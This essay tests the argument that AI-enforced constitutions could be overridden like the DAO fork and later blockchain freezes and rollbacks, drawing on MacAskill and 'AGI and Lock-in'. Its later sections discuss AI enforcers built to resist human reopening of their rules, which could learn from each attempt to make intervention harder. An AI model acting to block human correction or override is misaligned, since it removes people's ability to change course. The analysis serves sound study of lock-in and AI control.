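# How far the lessons of blockchain "code is law" apply to institutions enforced by advanced AI

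## Blockchain rules, the DAO reversal and the proposal for an AI-enforced constitution

"Code is law" is a slogan from blockchains, the shared digital ledgers on which Bitcoin and similar currencies run. It means that once a program is running on such a ledger, whatever the program does settles who owns what, and no court, company or majority should overrule it. The principle faced a hard case in 2016, when an investment fund called The DAO lost about a third of its money through a flaw in its own program. Within five weeks, the people who ran the Ethereum blockchain had moved the money back.

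Writers on the long-term future have since described another kind of rule that would be hard to undo, a constitution that advanced AI systems would interpret and enforce, perhaps for millions of years. People may always find a way around automatic rules eventually, but the events of 2016 support that conclusion for an AI-enforced constitution only if it shares the features of the blockchain that allowed people to intervene. Whether it does depends on how each system works.

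### Blockchains, operators and forks

A blockchain is a list of transactions, grouped into blocks, of which thousands of computers each keep a copy. There is no master copy, so the computers need a procedure for agreeing on which block comes next. Nathan Schneider describes the two usual procedures in the introduction to *Proof of Stake* (2022), a collection of essays by Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who first proposed Ethereum. Under proof of work, miners use computing power and electricity to solve mathematical puzzles, and receive payment for the blocks they add. Under proof of stake, validators put up tokens, which they lose if they try to corrupt the blockchain. Ethereum used proof of work in 2016 and changed to proof of stake in 2022. A blockchain's operators are its miners or validators and everyone else who runs the software that checks their blocks.

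The operators check only form. *Now the Code Runs Itself* (Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues, 2018) points out that a block enters Bitcoin's ledger because it passes an algorithmic test, regardless of who is paying whom or for what.

Ethereum's main addition to Bitcoin's design was the smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that moves digital assets automatically when its conditions hold. Whoever calls a smart contract pays a fee, known as gas, that rises with the amount of computation. If the call fails halfway, the balances go back to what they were, but the caller still pays. (This looks like a billing detail. It sank one of the rescue plans of 2016.)

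The ledger's rules are software, and people can write new versions. A soft fork tightens the rules in a way that old software still accepts, and a majority of miners or validators can enforce it. A hard fork changes the rules or the records in a way that old software rejects, so the chain splits in two unless everyone upgrades. *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, an essay that a Bitcoin developer wrote during the crisis, explains that miners can use a soft fork to freeze funds by leaving out every transaction that touches them and refusing to build on any block that includes one. According to the essay, Ethereum mining was so concentrated that this took the cooperation of only two or three people. Taking the funds back requires a hard fork, because somebody has to move them without a valid signature from the holder, which the existing rules forbid.

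The idea that code can act as law predates blockchain. In a 1996 passage quoted by Reijers and colleagues, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig observed that regulation in the physical world relies mainly on the cooperation of the people it governs, whereas software "can enforce its control directly". Lessig was describing how software constrains people, but blockchain enthusiasts turned his observation into a view about how things ought to be. According to *Earl of Etherereums Case* (2016), Ethereum's community rallied behind the hope of a government "of laws and not of men" in which every law would be a piece of software.

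The DAO's founders wrote the "code is law" view into their terms. If any description of the fund conflicted with what its program did, "The DAO's code controls", according to a passage a reader quoted in the comments under *Hard Forks*, a blog post from the week of the reversal. A code-as-law arrangement is a set of rules whose authors intend the running program to have final authority. The DAO's terms covered only the fund and its investors. The fund ran on Ethereum, whose operators, in that role, had promised it nothing.

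### The DAO, April to July 2016

The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation") was a venture fund with no managers. It opened on 30 April 2016 and for four weeks sold tokens for ether, Ethereum's currency. Token holders would then vote on which projects to finance. The fund raised some 11.5 million ether, worth about $150 million. A holder who wanted to leave could call a function named "split", which moved their share into a new, smaller fund called a "child DAO".

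The flaw was that this function moved the caller's share of the ether before reducing the caller's recorded balance. Between those two steps, it handed control to a program of the caller's choosing, which could call "split" again. Because the recorded balance had not yet been reduced, the function would move the same share again, for as long as the caller kept repeating the call. Programmers had been discussing this class of bug in public for more than a week, and fixes were waiting for the token holders' approval, when somebody exploited it.

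The DAO was attacked on 17 June 2016. While the attack was still going on, Buterin (2016) wrote in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the attacker was calling "split" from inside "split" and collecting ether many times over in a single transaction. The attacker took 3.6 million ether, which Hacking Distributed (2016), a computer-security blog, valued at around $53 million. Other accounts give $50 million or $40 million, partly because the price of ether moved.

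The attacker could not immediately spend the stolen ether because it sat in a child DAO, and the fund's code held every child DAO in a creation period before anyone could withdraw money. Buterin put the wait at about 27 days, and *Security Alert* (Lange, 2016) later gave 14 July as the earliest withdrawal date. The delay left time to debate a reversal. On 17 June, the day of the attack, Buterin, the best-known person in Ethereum, was already treating human agreement as a safeguard against faulty code, which seems at odds with "code is law". His post that day advised contract authors to avoid smart contracts holding more than about $10 million, but made an exception for systems whose value already rests on social agreement, because a community can easily "hard fork" those if a bug turns up.

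A group of volunteers tried to take the rest of the money before the attacker could. Nobody had the authority to lock the fund, so they used the same flaw to drain the remainder, originally worth about $100 million, into a child DAO of their own. Fortune (2016) reported that the group went by the name Robin Hood and that its effort partly succeeded. The program handled the rescue exactly as it had handled the theft, because its terms did not distinguish between them.

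According to Hacking Distributed, even after the rescue investors would get back only 0.70 ether for each ether they had put in, provided the attacker's share stayed frozen and the volunteers returned theirs. Without a fork, investors stood to lose between 30% and 100%.

On the first day, Buterin had proposed a soft fork to freeze the attacker's share. Miners would treat as invalid any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or one of its child DAOs. No past transaction would change. In *DAO Wars*, Szilágyi (2016) asked the miners to decide by using the gas limit, which caps the computation in each block and which they already controlled. To activate the freeze, they had to lower the limit so that it was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000. They were working towards a date of 30 June.

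Two days before it, on 28 June, Hacking Distributed published the objection that ended the plan. Miners cannot in general know what a program will do without running it, so an attacker could send them a long computation that touched the frozen fund only in its last step. Miners would run the whole computation, find that the new rule made the transaction invalid, and collect no fee. The attacker could repeat this at almost no cost, and could even offer an enormous fee to get to the front of the queue, knowing they would never have to pay it. Blocks would be mostly empty. Searching each transaction in advance for the forbidden address would not help much, because a programmer can disguise an address in many ways.

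The same day, Lange rated both the likelihood and the severity of the problem as high in a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, and suggested that the community vote against the soft fork until somebody found a better solution. The developers dropped the fork. Ethereum had defended itself against floods of junk transactions by always charging the sender for computation, and a rule aimed at one account would have removed that defence for everybody.

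The remaining option was the hard fork. Hacking Distributed had called it the cleanest and most secure option technically, but declined to enter the debate over whether it was right. Wilcke published the specification on 15 July in *To fork or not to fork* (2016). At the start of block 1,920,000, the software would move all the ether in The DAO, its child DAOs and some associated accounts into a new smart contract that would only pay out 1 ether for every 100 DAO tokens handed in. Wilcke wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision, and turned to a vote.

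The vote ran on a website called carbonvote. Holders of ether sent an empty transaction to one address for yes or another for no, and the site weighted each vote by the ether in the sender's account. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) puts support at over 85%, and Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* puts it at 87% at the last update. Buterin put turnout at 4.5% in a December 2017 essay. If that is a share of all ether, then holders of a little under 4% of the currency voted for the change.

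The vote decided less than people often suppose. By Wilcke's account, the tally would set the default option in Geth, one of the main programs for running an Ethereum node, and anyone could still pick the other option. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* nonetheless describes the fork as "finalised via carbonvote". Defaults are powerful, and the Bitcoin developer had warned in the essay weeks earlier that in times of controversy official releases are "highly persuasive at best, coercive at worst". But low turnout is a weaker objection to a poll that sets a default than to one that binds people. The operators' next actions are better evidence of consent.

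The fork went through on 20 July. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported the same day that it had moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the volunteers' funds into the refund contract, and that roughly 85% of miners were working on the changed chain. CoinDesk, a trade news site, reported that investors made 1,188 withdrawals in the first six hours, taking out about 43% of the money. The attack had also left leftovers and odd cases that did not fit the formula of 1 ether per 100 tokens. For those, the plan relied on a person, The DAO's curator, to hand out the ether "as appropriate".

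*EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the official record compiled afterwards, describes the fork as an "irregular state change". At block 1,920,000, operators accepted a single entry that Ethereum's rules did not allow, a transfer out of a list of accounts whose holders had not signed for it. Every transaction of 17 June stayed in the history, and the general rules were the same after that block as before it. Fortune's description of the fork as a full rollback that in essence rewrote the ledger is therefore misleading, though common. Ten blocks from that point on had to carry the label "dao-hard-fork" to distinguish the changed chain from the unchanged one. A minority of operators kept the unchanged chain going as Ethereum Classic, and everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned coins on both chains, as Buterin (2016) explained to users in *Onward from the Hard Fork*.

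People disagreed sharply about whether the fork was a success. *Hard Forks* argues that it was, because adaptability matters more than immutability for a technology this young. Some readers replied that it was a bailout. One gave the example of a company that uses a smart contract to hedge against a bank's default. The bank defaults and the contract pays, but the public is outraged and the developers reverse the payment, which leaves the company broke because it had counted on the money. The Bitcoin developer was also worried about precedent. Once operators have frozen funds for one good reason, they might find it hard to refuse a police force or foreign government that brings them another. These critics accept that the fork worked, but object that if people can set a rule aside to stop a thief, they can also set it aside to act against somebody who is merely unpopular.

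Reijers and colleagues connect the episode to a dispute in legal theory. Hans Kelsen held that a legal order can consist entirely of rules, each authorised by another, and that it ultimately rests on a presupposed "basic norm" rather than a ruler's will. Carl Schmitt, from whose Nazism they expressly distance themselves, replied that rules apply only in normal conditions and that somebody has to decide when conditions are no longer normal. A blockchain is about as close as anyone has come to building the kind of order Kelsen described. The fork looks like Schmitt's exception, but the fit is imperfect because no single sovereign decided it. Developers wrote the code, a few coin holders voted, and most miners went along. The DAO's program contained nothing that could judge whether something had gone wrong, so people outside it had to make that judgement. Under proposals for AI enforcement,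 the AI system would make it.

### A constitution with AI enforcers

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) is an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It argues that several coming developments could make some effects of present actions last, in reply to sceptics who think all such effects will fade over the centuries. The first of these developments is an institution that runs on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human being.

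Suppose that after AGI arrives, one power, such as a country, company, alliance or world government, dominates the world militarily. It wants to fix a constitution in place indefinitely, however complicated that constitution is. According to MacAskill, it could do the following.

1. Align an AGI with the constitution, so that the system understands it and has its enforcement as a goal. (Alignment is the property of an AI system that it reliably pursues the goals its makers meant it to have.)
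2. Give the AGI the power to enforce the constitution. The system might run the country outright. Alternatively, the builders of all military and police AIs and robots might design them to obey the constitution, prevent violations of it, watch for anyone trying to build disloyal machines of the same kind, and turn to the constitutional AGI when a point is unclear or in dispute.
3. Store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, in several places, so that the loss of one copy does no harm.
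4. Reload the original AGI to check that its working successors, which go on learning and changing, still hold to the goals they started with. MacAskill likens this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

An AI enforcer is an AI system, or a group of them, with the goal of upholding given rules and the power to do so. An AI-enforced institution is one in which AI enforcers do the essential work, including interpretation and coercion.

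The recipe does not strictly need the world domination in the example. A single country could follow the same steps at home, and the result could last indefinitely if that country later became dominant or could keep a stable share of world power. Two countries could also bind themselves to a treaty this way, but they would need to verify that all the military and police AIs on both sides were loyal to it, which would require much better tools for reading an AI system's goals from its weights. MacAskill thinks both parties would probably want some such treaties, though not necessarily everlasting ones, to avoid the losses from economic conflict and war. The essay describes a single dominant power in the decades after AGI as reasonably likely but does not recommend one.

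Ethereum already does one of the four steps well, which is to keep many copies in many places. On 20 July 2016, The DAO's program was intact on thousands of computers. The copies did not protect the outcome, because they had no goal of preserving it and no power over the people who ran them. The proposal therefore depends mainly on the AI having that goal and that power, and MacAskill takes the argument for both from an earlier and much longer work.

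### The three claims of *AGI and Lock-in*

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes three claims, all assuming that AGI exists. The first is that people will be able to preserve very detailed specifications of values and goals far into the future without losing any information. The second is that, with enough investment, people will be able to build AGI-based institutions that have a high probability of pursuing such values competently and faithfully until something outside stops them or the values call for stopping. The third is that such an institution could last at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if those who hold the large majority of the world's wealth and military strength agreed to found it and gave it the means to defend itself.

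The claim about preservation is the easiest to check, and it rests on digital error correction. If each copy of a stored bit has an independent 1% chance of flipping, taking the majority value of three copies gives the wrong answer about 3 times in 10,000. With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 100,000, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of copies grows. Reliable computation takes moderately more work than reliable storage, since protecting a calculation of *w* steps from errors requires a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*. These results assume that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a data centre damages every bit in it at once. Finnveden and colleagues therefore add copies in distant places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy the information.

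The copies would also hold more information than a text. The Bible's writers did not write down enough for anyone to know what they would have thought about a dilemma created by a new technology. An AGI that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with an institution's founders could answer that kind of question about them.

The claim about faithful pursuit has the most demanding condition, a solution to the alignment problem, which Finnveden and colleagues say nobody has. They suspect that enough time and effort would produce one, because developers could design AI systems to want one thing more single-mindedly than people do, test them in large numbers of simulated situations, and perhaps read their thoughts directly. If people keep building more capable AI without solving alignment, they think misaligned AI is more likely to end up in charge than the familiar world of human politics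 is to return.

An aligned AI system might not stay aligned, because it has to keep learning. If its values are bound up with its habits and rules of thumb, as human values seem to be, new experience could change them. This is value drift, an unintended change over time in the goals that a person, an AI system or an institution acts on. Finnveden and colleagues propose several countermeasures. The institution could put hard decisions to a freshly reset copy of the original system, or to several copies that learn the background in different ways and then debate the decision. It could take majority votes among systems with slightly different histories, which would cancel random drift, and reset routine systems to a tested state at short intervals. A very cautious institution could keep its systems away from any line of thought that might change their values, at the extreme by halting progress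 in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that these measures could practically eliminate internal drift. They say they would be wrong if all serious moral reflection leads to similar values, because then only institutions that refuse to reflect could keep arbitrary ones.

Finnveden and colleagues' claim about duration concerns a "dominant institution", one that has uncontested military and economic superiority and tries to keep it. Such an institution could build loyal AI systems that far outnumber its possible opponents, and could watch those opponents closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Natural disasters large enough to threaten civilisation are rare, and the worst of them do most of their harm by blocking sunlight for some years, which machines with another source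 of energy could survive. They allow exceptions for alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, and physical events on the scale of the universe.

They call their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption "solid", and those about alignment and drift "somewhat less certain". They write that they know of no credible objection to total stability, but also that they have no argument that identifies and excludes every possible source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve that by simply stagnating. They give at least a 20% probability that stability is feasible for a trillion years, and say this seems more likely than not if aliens are set aside. These are the considered judgements of three people, untested by experiment. The arguments about alignment are among the less certain,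 yet the rest depend on them, because even a perfectly preserved constitution with unlimited force behind it is no use to its founders if the AI enforcers pursue other goals.

Finnveden and colleagues also stress that their claims are about "feasibility as opposed to likelihood". Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they could not later change. Their short discussion of likelihood gives reasons on both sides. Getting rival powers to agree looks like a bigger obstacle than the expense. But some authoritarian rulers have clearly wanted lasting influence, and rivals who cannot trust each other's promises might welcome a machine that could hold them both to a compromise. A dominant power would also not have to commit to permanence at the start. It could secure stability for a few decades, then a few centuries, and decide along the way what to preserve.

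### Two meanings of "lock-in"

The result is usually called lock-in, a word writers use in two ways. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord applies it when key aspects of a civilisation's future have become "almost impossible to change". By that definition, lock-in depends on whether anyone is able to make the change.

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, so that far fewer outcomes have a non-negligible probability. These are the probabilities that an imaginary observer would assign after seeing the histories of millions of civilisations like this one, but without being able to predict things like the weather. Human extinction counts as lock-in under this definition. An institution that resists every influence except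 its citizens' votes might also count as locked in with respect to its other features.

Finnveden and colleagues depart from Ord because the ability to make a change is hard to define when the entities in charge have been designed not to want one. Suppose an AI enforcer could rewrite its constitution tomorrow but never will. Whether the constitution is "almost impossible to change" depends on whether the enforcer counts among those who might change it, and that question has no obvious answer. The predictive definition avoids the question. MacAskill prefers it for much the same reason, since in some of the central cases the people in power could change course but won't. One drawback is that the definition draws no sharp line, because "notable" uncertainty is a matter of degree. Finnveden and colleagues also concede that it puts a rash decision to freeze somebody's current opinions in the same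 category as a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

Bitcoin's supply limit of 21 million coins may be locked in on one definition but not the other. As Buterin explains in the 2017 essay, users are free to run whatever software they like, so if they all adopted a different program, that program would be Bitcoin. Together they could therefore lift the limit at any time, and if they count as someone who could make the change, the limit is not locked in on Ord's definition. It may still be locked in on the predictive definition, if they are sufficiently unlikely ever to lift it. The DAO's program was not locked in on either definition. The operators could override it all along, and on 17 June 2016 even a very well-informed observer would have hesitated to say whether they would.

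## The argument from blockchain reversals, premise by premise

The argument from blockchain reversals is that people will be able to override an AI-enforced constitution, just as Ethereum's operators overrode The DAO's program. The full argument is as follows:

1. People built some blockchain rules to be unchangeable.
2. People nevertheless reopened several of those rules when enough of them wanted to.
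3. Certain features of blockchains made that possible.
4. AI-enforced institutions would share those features.
5. So people could reopen the rules of an AI-enforced institution too.

The first two premises are documented facts. The third is a claim about causes, and the fourth is a prediction about institutions that nobody has built. Together they form an argument from analogy, and philosophers of science have described in some detail what such arguments need to succeed.

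### What an analogy has to carry over

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse compared sound with light. Echoes resemble reflections, and loudness resembles brightness. Hesse called such likenesses between subjects horizontal relations, and the causal links within each subject vertical relations. Sound echoes because it is a wave, for example. On her account, a known likeness supports a further one only if the two features are causally connected in the familiar subject and no essential part of that connection is known to be absent from the other subject.

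Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) turns this into a two-part test. Whoever offers an analogy must first state how the known features produce the result in the familiar case. They must then give some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, which means addressing any difference that would break it. An analogy that passes makes its conclusion plausible, but not necessarily probable.

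Many of the obvious likenesses between a blockchain and an AI-enforced institution fail the first part. Both put rules into software, apply them automatically, and keep copies in many places. None of this helped anyone move The DAO's ether. The copies, if anything, made this harder, because thousands of operators had to install new software. It helped that the operators were people who could choose which software to run, that everyone could see which accounts held the money, and that there was time to act. In an essay of 4 July 2016, when the fork was still a proposal, Buterin wrote that a rescue was possible only because The DAO's rules put a long delay on every action. The fourth premise has to be about features like these three.

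### Which rules people had meant to be fixed

A reversal supports the second premise only if it overrode something that was supposed to be final. Some reversals that look like evidence for the argument don't meet this condition, because they changed rules that nobody had designed to be permanent. Reijers and colleagues describe Tezos, a blockchain whose first protocol included a procedure for amending the protocol, including the procedure itself. Holders of Tezos coins who change a rule this way are following the protocol's own procedure.

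The Sui blockchain is harder to classify. On 22 May 2025 an attacker used fake tokens to exploit a flaw in the mathematical code of Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui, and took about $223 million. Roughly $61 million had moved to Ethereum before Sui's validators froze the remaining $162 million, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. Bybit's *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025), a survey by a cryptocurrency exchange's security team, explains that the validators added the attacker's addresses to a list in their configuration files and restarted their machines. They then refused any transaction those addresses signed.

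To give the money back, the validators had to move it without the attacker's signature, and they voted on whether to do so. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* sets out the terms. Votes counted in proportion to stake, and the foundation's own stake did not count. To pass, the proposal needed more than half of the stake to vote yes or no, and more yes than no. Voting opened on 27 May and could have lasted a week, but closed after two days because the remaining votes could not change the result. Validators with 90.9% of the stake had voted yes. Coinlive put abstentions at 1.5% and non-voters at 7.2%, so well under 1% voted no.

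The upgrade was narrow. It let one specified address act as each of the attacker's two addresses, for one specified transaction per address. The money then went into a wallet that required four of six signatures, with two keys each held by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the security auditor OtterSec. The foundation told voters that the voting contract's source code was the authoritative account of the voting rules.

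In *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, Jakobson likens the vote to the DAO fork. Participation was over 90% of stake, against about 4.5% in the 2016 poll, but the two figures measure different things because Sui's validators voted with coins that other people had delegated to them. A holder who disagreed had to notice the vote within days and move their coins to a validator who shared their view. The result is therefore good evidence that the validators agreed, but rather weak evidence of what everyone else thought. The validators had also imposed the freeze before anybody voted.

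Sui's software had included the freezing feature since April 2023, according to Bybit, but the public learned of it only when the validators used it. A user who read the promises and not the code could reasonably have believed that a valid signature was enough to move money, even though the developers had given validators a way to block transfers. So Sui is an example of people reopening a rule that only looked final.

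The same doubt applies to a case from April 2026. Thieves had taken $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO, and part of it was on Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions cheaply and records them on Ethereum. Arbitrum has an elected Security Council of twelve, any nine of whom can replace the network's core contracts immediately. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced one contract with a version that could send a transaction as if it came from the thieves, and used it to move 30,766 ether to an address out of their reach. It restored the original contract in the same operation. The ether was worth $71 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

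Most of the Arbitrum users who replied to the council's announcement thanked it, but several then asked what would stop it from doing the same thing in a less clear case. One pointed out that the power to impersonate any address could be used for more than recovering stolen money, though the council had removed the function right after using it. Another complained that there were no published criteria for an emergency. But anyone could have known about the council in advance. It held an upgrade key, a built-in power to override the running program, and using such a key is closer to amending a constitution than to breaking it.

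Two further cases from 2026 fit the argument better. On 30 August somebody drove up the price of a thinly traded token about a hundredfold, used it as collateral, and borrowed $120.4 million from Tectonic, a lending service on the Cronos blockchain. The validators halted the chain and restarted it from the last block before the attack. According to Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (the text gives the larger sum), this discarded nearly 11,000 blocks. Almost two hours of transactions were erased, including those of people who had nothing to do with Tectonic. The rollback recovered about $111.2 million. The DAO fork, by contrast, had moved the ether out of a long list of accounts without erasing any past transactions.

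Harmony, another blockchain, announced a similar plan the same month after an attacker forged trillions of its tokens (Faridi 2026, *Harmony Protocol Plans Network Rollback After Token Forgery Exploit*). A blockchain is supposed to make a payment final once later blocks have been added after it. The first two premises therefore still hold, though fewer cases support them than a simple count of interventions would suggest.

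### The thefts that nobody reversed

The second premise has a different weakness. If "enough people" means as many as it took to get a reversal, the premise is true by definition, and no refusal could count against it. It is informative only if we can measure what people wanted independently of whether the reversal happened. It also doesn't establish how often people who wanted a reversal got one, and a list of famous reversals can't show this because it leaves out the failed attempts.

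Most thefts are not reversed, and a very large recent one shows that stolen tokens are easier to block when a company issues them. On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance, across ten blockchains. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether and Circle, two companies that issue tokens worth a dollar each, blocked about $1.8 billion of their tokens within 40 minutes of the main sweep. About $2.4 billion more was in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer. By 22 November the total frozen had reached $2.85 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), while $2.35 billion remained in wallets linked to the attack. Binance had not confirmed how much it had recovered.

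This is better evidence about causes than a comparison of separate thefts, because the thief, the victim and the day were the same for every coin. The coins differed in whether somebody had the power to stop each one. The Cetus theft has the same structure. Validators on Sui froze the attacker's money there, but they could not freeze the share that had reached Ethereum, and Cetus had to cover that share with other money. On Cronos, $9.19 million had left before the halt, so the rewind could not recover it.

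Having the power to reverse a transaction is still not enough, as the Parity wallets showed. Parity, a company that wrote Ethereum software, made a popular wallet that required several people to sign each payment. To save on fees, the wallets kept most of their code in one shared smart contract. In November 2017 a user found that this contract had no owner, made themselves its owner, and triggered its self-destruct function, apparently without meaning to do damage. The 587 wallets that relied on the contract lost the code they needed to send money, which left about 514,000 ether, worth more than $150 million, stuck inside them.

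The technical remedy was simpler than it had been for The DAO. A hard fork could restore the missing code at its old address and make the wallets usable again, without taking ether from a thief. One editor of Ethereum's improvement proposals resigned over an early proposal to standardize how such requests were handled, worried that taking part might break Japanese law. A specific proposal to restore the Parity code, EIP-999, went to a coin-weighted poll in April 2018, with about 55% of the ether polled against it and 39% for it. The developers never adopted it, and the ether remained inaccessible.

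A fork was just as available as in 2016, but people wanted one less. The DAO had held about 14% of all the ether in existence, while the Parity wallets held roughly half of one per cent, so far fewer people stood to gain. More than half of the stuck ether belonged to a foundation with close ties to Parity's own founder, which made a rescue look like a favour. In 2016 a thief was going to take the money in July, so the operators had to decide by then, whereas a decision on the Parity ether could wait indefinitely. The 2016 split was also a recent memory. It is hard to tell from one refusal which of these reasons mattered most.

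Bybit, an exchange that lost about $1.5 billion to thieves in February 2025, examined how common the power to intervene is. Its team used an AI model to search the code of 166 blockchains and checked the results by hand. The team found 16 on which operators or a foundation could already freeze an account, and 19 more where this would take modest changes. Of the 16, five had the list of blocked accounts written into public code, ten kept it in configuration files, and one kept it in a smart contract that an administrator could update immediately.

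That leaves 131 blockchains, or 79%, with no such feature. The sample consists of networks that Bybit supports, so it is not random, and the count of chains with the feature is disputed in at least one case. According to Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues*, VeChain replied that blocking an address on its network first requires a decision by community governance. The count may also be too low. The team says it first missed the freezing code of a chain called Plume because the code was in a second repository, yet Plume appears in neither of the published groups.

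A bigger problem with reading the 79% as a measure of permanence is that operators add the feature when they need it, and a survey of existing code doesn't capture their power to do so. VeChain added its list in December 2019, after a theft of $6.6 million from its foundation. BNB Chain added one in October 2022, when an attacker forged $570 million worth of its coins, and kept all but $100–110 million from leaving. Aptos, a close relative of Sui, had no freeze when Cetus lost its money but had one by 4 July. Polygon, which was among the 131, now plans a hard fork to recover coins from five blocked addresses, with the main network due to change on 10 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Polygon Sets Dec. 3 Salvador Test Ahead of Targeted POL Recovery Rollout* (2026).

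### Six escape routes and their conditions

The cases so far include most of the ways people have changed, reversed, bypassed or left rules that were meant to be fixed. The third premise amounts to a claim about what each of these methods depends on.

| Escape route | What people do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forking | Run new software that changes a rule or a record | Enough operators willing to switch, and users who treat the result as the real chain |
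| A freeze by operators | Refuse all transactions from certain accounts | A majority of miners or validators, a cheap way to recognise the transactions, and assets that have not left |
| An upgrade key | Override the program through a power built into it | Key holders who are willing to act and able to agree |
| Exploiting a flaw | Use the program in a way its authors did not foresee | A mistake in the code, and an enforcer that carries out whatever the code permits |
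| A court order | Compel somebody to hand over assets or leave them alone | A person or company within the court's reach who is able to comply |
| Walking away | Sell up, or carry on elsewhere under other rules | Somewhere to go, and nobody who can block the exit |

Forks, freezes, upgrade keys and court orders all depend on someone who already has some control over the system, such as a validator, a council member, or a company with an office and a bank account. If they refuse to act, the reversal cannot happen that way, as the owners of the Parity wallets discovered. Control over a power can also pass to someone else once it is in use. Arbitrum's token holders voted by 90.96% to release the ether their council had frozen, but a court order of 1 May 2026 had already restricted the transfer, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026).

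Unlike the other routes, exploiting a flaw and walking away need nobody's permission. The thief who drained The DAO did not have to persuade anyone, and neither did the volunteers who drained it to protect its investors, or whoever moved $61 million out of Sui. Both routes are open to people with no standing in the system, so they are the natural ones to look for in an institution whose rules humans no longer enforce. But they also depend most on an enforcer that cannot recognize what is happening or cannot follow someone who leaves.

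The table also shows why the fourth premise cannot be true or false as a whole. Blockchain rules were reopened through six different mechanisms, and an AI-enforced institution might have some of them without the others. It might have an upgrade key but no exit, or flaws in its rules but no operators who could refuse to run them. The reopening of blockchain rules therefore doesn't establish that an AI-enforced institution's rules will be reopened too.

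### The opposite reading

One could draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. The Parity ether stayed stuck, although its owners had money, friends among the developers and a technically easy remedy. Thieves have kept most of what they stole. The rules were enforced by very simple programs that could not detect attempts to get around them, let alone respond. If rules held so often under such weak enforcement, they should hold better with a more capable enforcer.

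This is also an analogy, so it has to pass the same test. In the Parity case, the rules held because the people who could have changed them decided not to, some out of principle and others because they feared another split. The code did not make the rules hold, since it had destroyed itself. An AI enforcer would take over the decision those people made. The Ethereum community's restraint in 2018 is therefore no better evidence of how an AI system would decide than the community's willingness to intervene in 2016.

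Code was enough by itself to constrain people who had no influence over the operators. Nobody could forge a signature or persuade a smart contract to pay. This looks more like a strength that an AI enforcer could share, but code had it partly because it was too simple to be persuaded. An enforcer that can understand a constitution can also understand an argument for making an exception to it. Greater capability removes some weaknesses of simple code and may introduce others, so a more capable enforcer is not necessarily harder to influence.

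The two readings also differ in strength. The conclusion that people could reopen an AI-enforced institution requires only that some route stays open, so a few successes among many failures are enough to support it, provided the causes carry over. The long time spans in *AGI and Lock-in* seem to strengthen this conclusion. If every crisis gives people a 1% chance of reopening the rules, the chance of at least one success after a hundred independent crises is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

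That calculation assumes that the chance stays the same. If an enforcer learns from each attempt and halves the chance every time, the chances add up to less than 2% over any number of crises. VeChain, BNB Chain and Aptos all made intervention easier after seeing a theft, but their operators wanted to be able to intervene. An AI enforcer with the goal of upholding its rules would have reason to make it harder. So the case for "eventually" depends on whether attempts get easier or harder, and the blockchain record cannot settle that for an enforcer with different aims.

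### Buterin's comparison and the order of ability

In his July 2016 essay, Buterin argued that AI safety and cryptoeconomics, the design of incentives for systems like blockchains, have something to teach each other. He thought researchers in both fields were working on fundamentally the same problem, which was how to regulate something complex, clever and unpredictable with "a very simple and dumb system whose properties once created are inflexible".

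Buterin gave one example from AI safety and one from cryptoeconomics. A superintelligent AI told to cure cancer may conclude that the most reliable way is to kill everyone, which satisfies the instruction but defeats its purpose. The DAO's developers intended the "split" function for one use, but their code allowed another. In each case a cleverer party finds a gap between a rule as written and what its authors meant. Buterin described AI safety as agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, and cryptoeconomics as agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150. He admitted that these were different problems but thought the similarities were "not to be scoffed at".

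The numbers are a joke, but their serious point counts against extending the comparison to AI enforcement. In both of Buterin's cases the regulated party is more able than the regulator. That is a large part of why The DAO's rules failed: a person could spend weeks looking for something the program would do by mistake, and the program could not examine what that person was doing. In an AI-enforced institution, the AI is the regulator. On Buterin's scale, an IQ of 6,000 would be controlling people with an IQ of 150, and anyone looking for a gap in the rules would face a regulator better at finding gaps. In Hesse's terms, an essential part of the causal link would be missing from the AI case.

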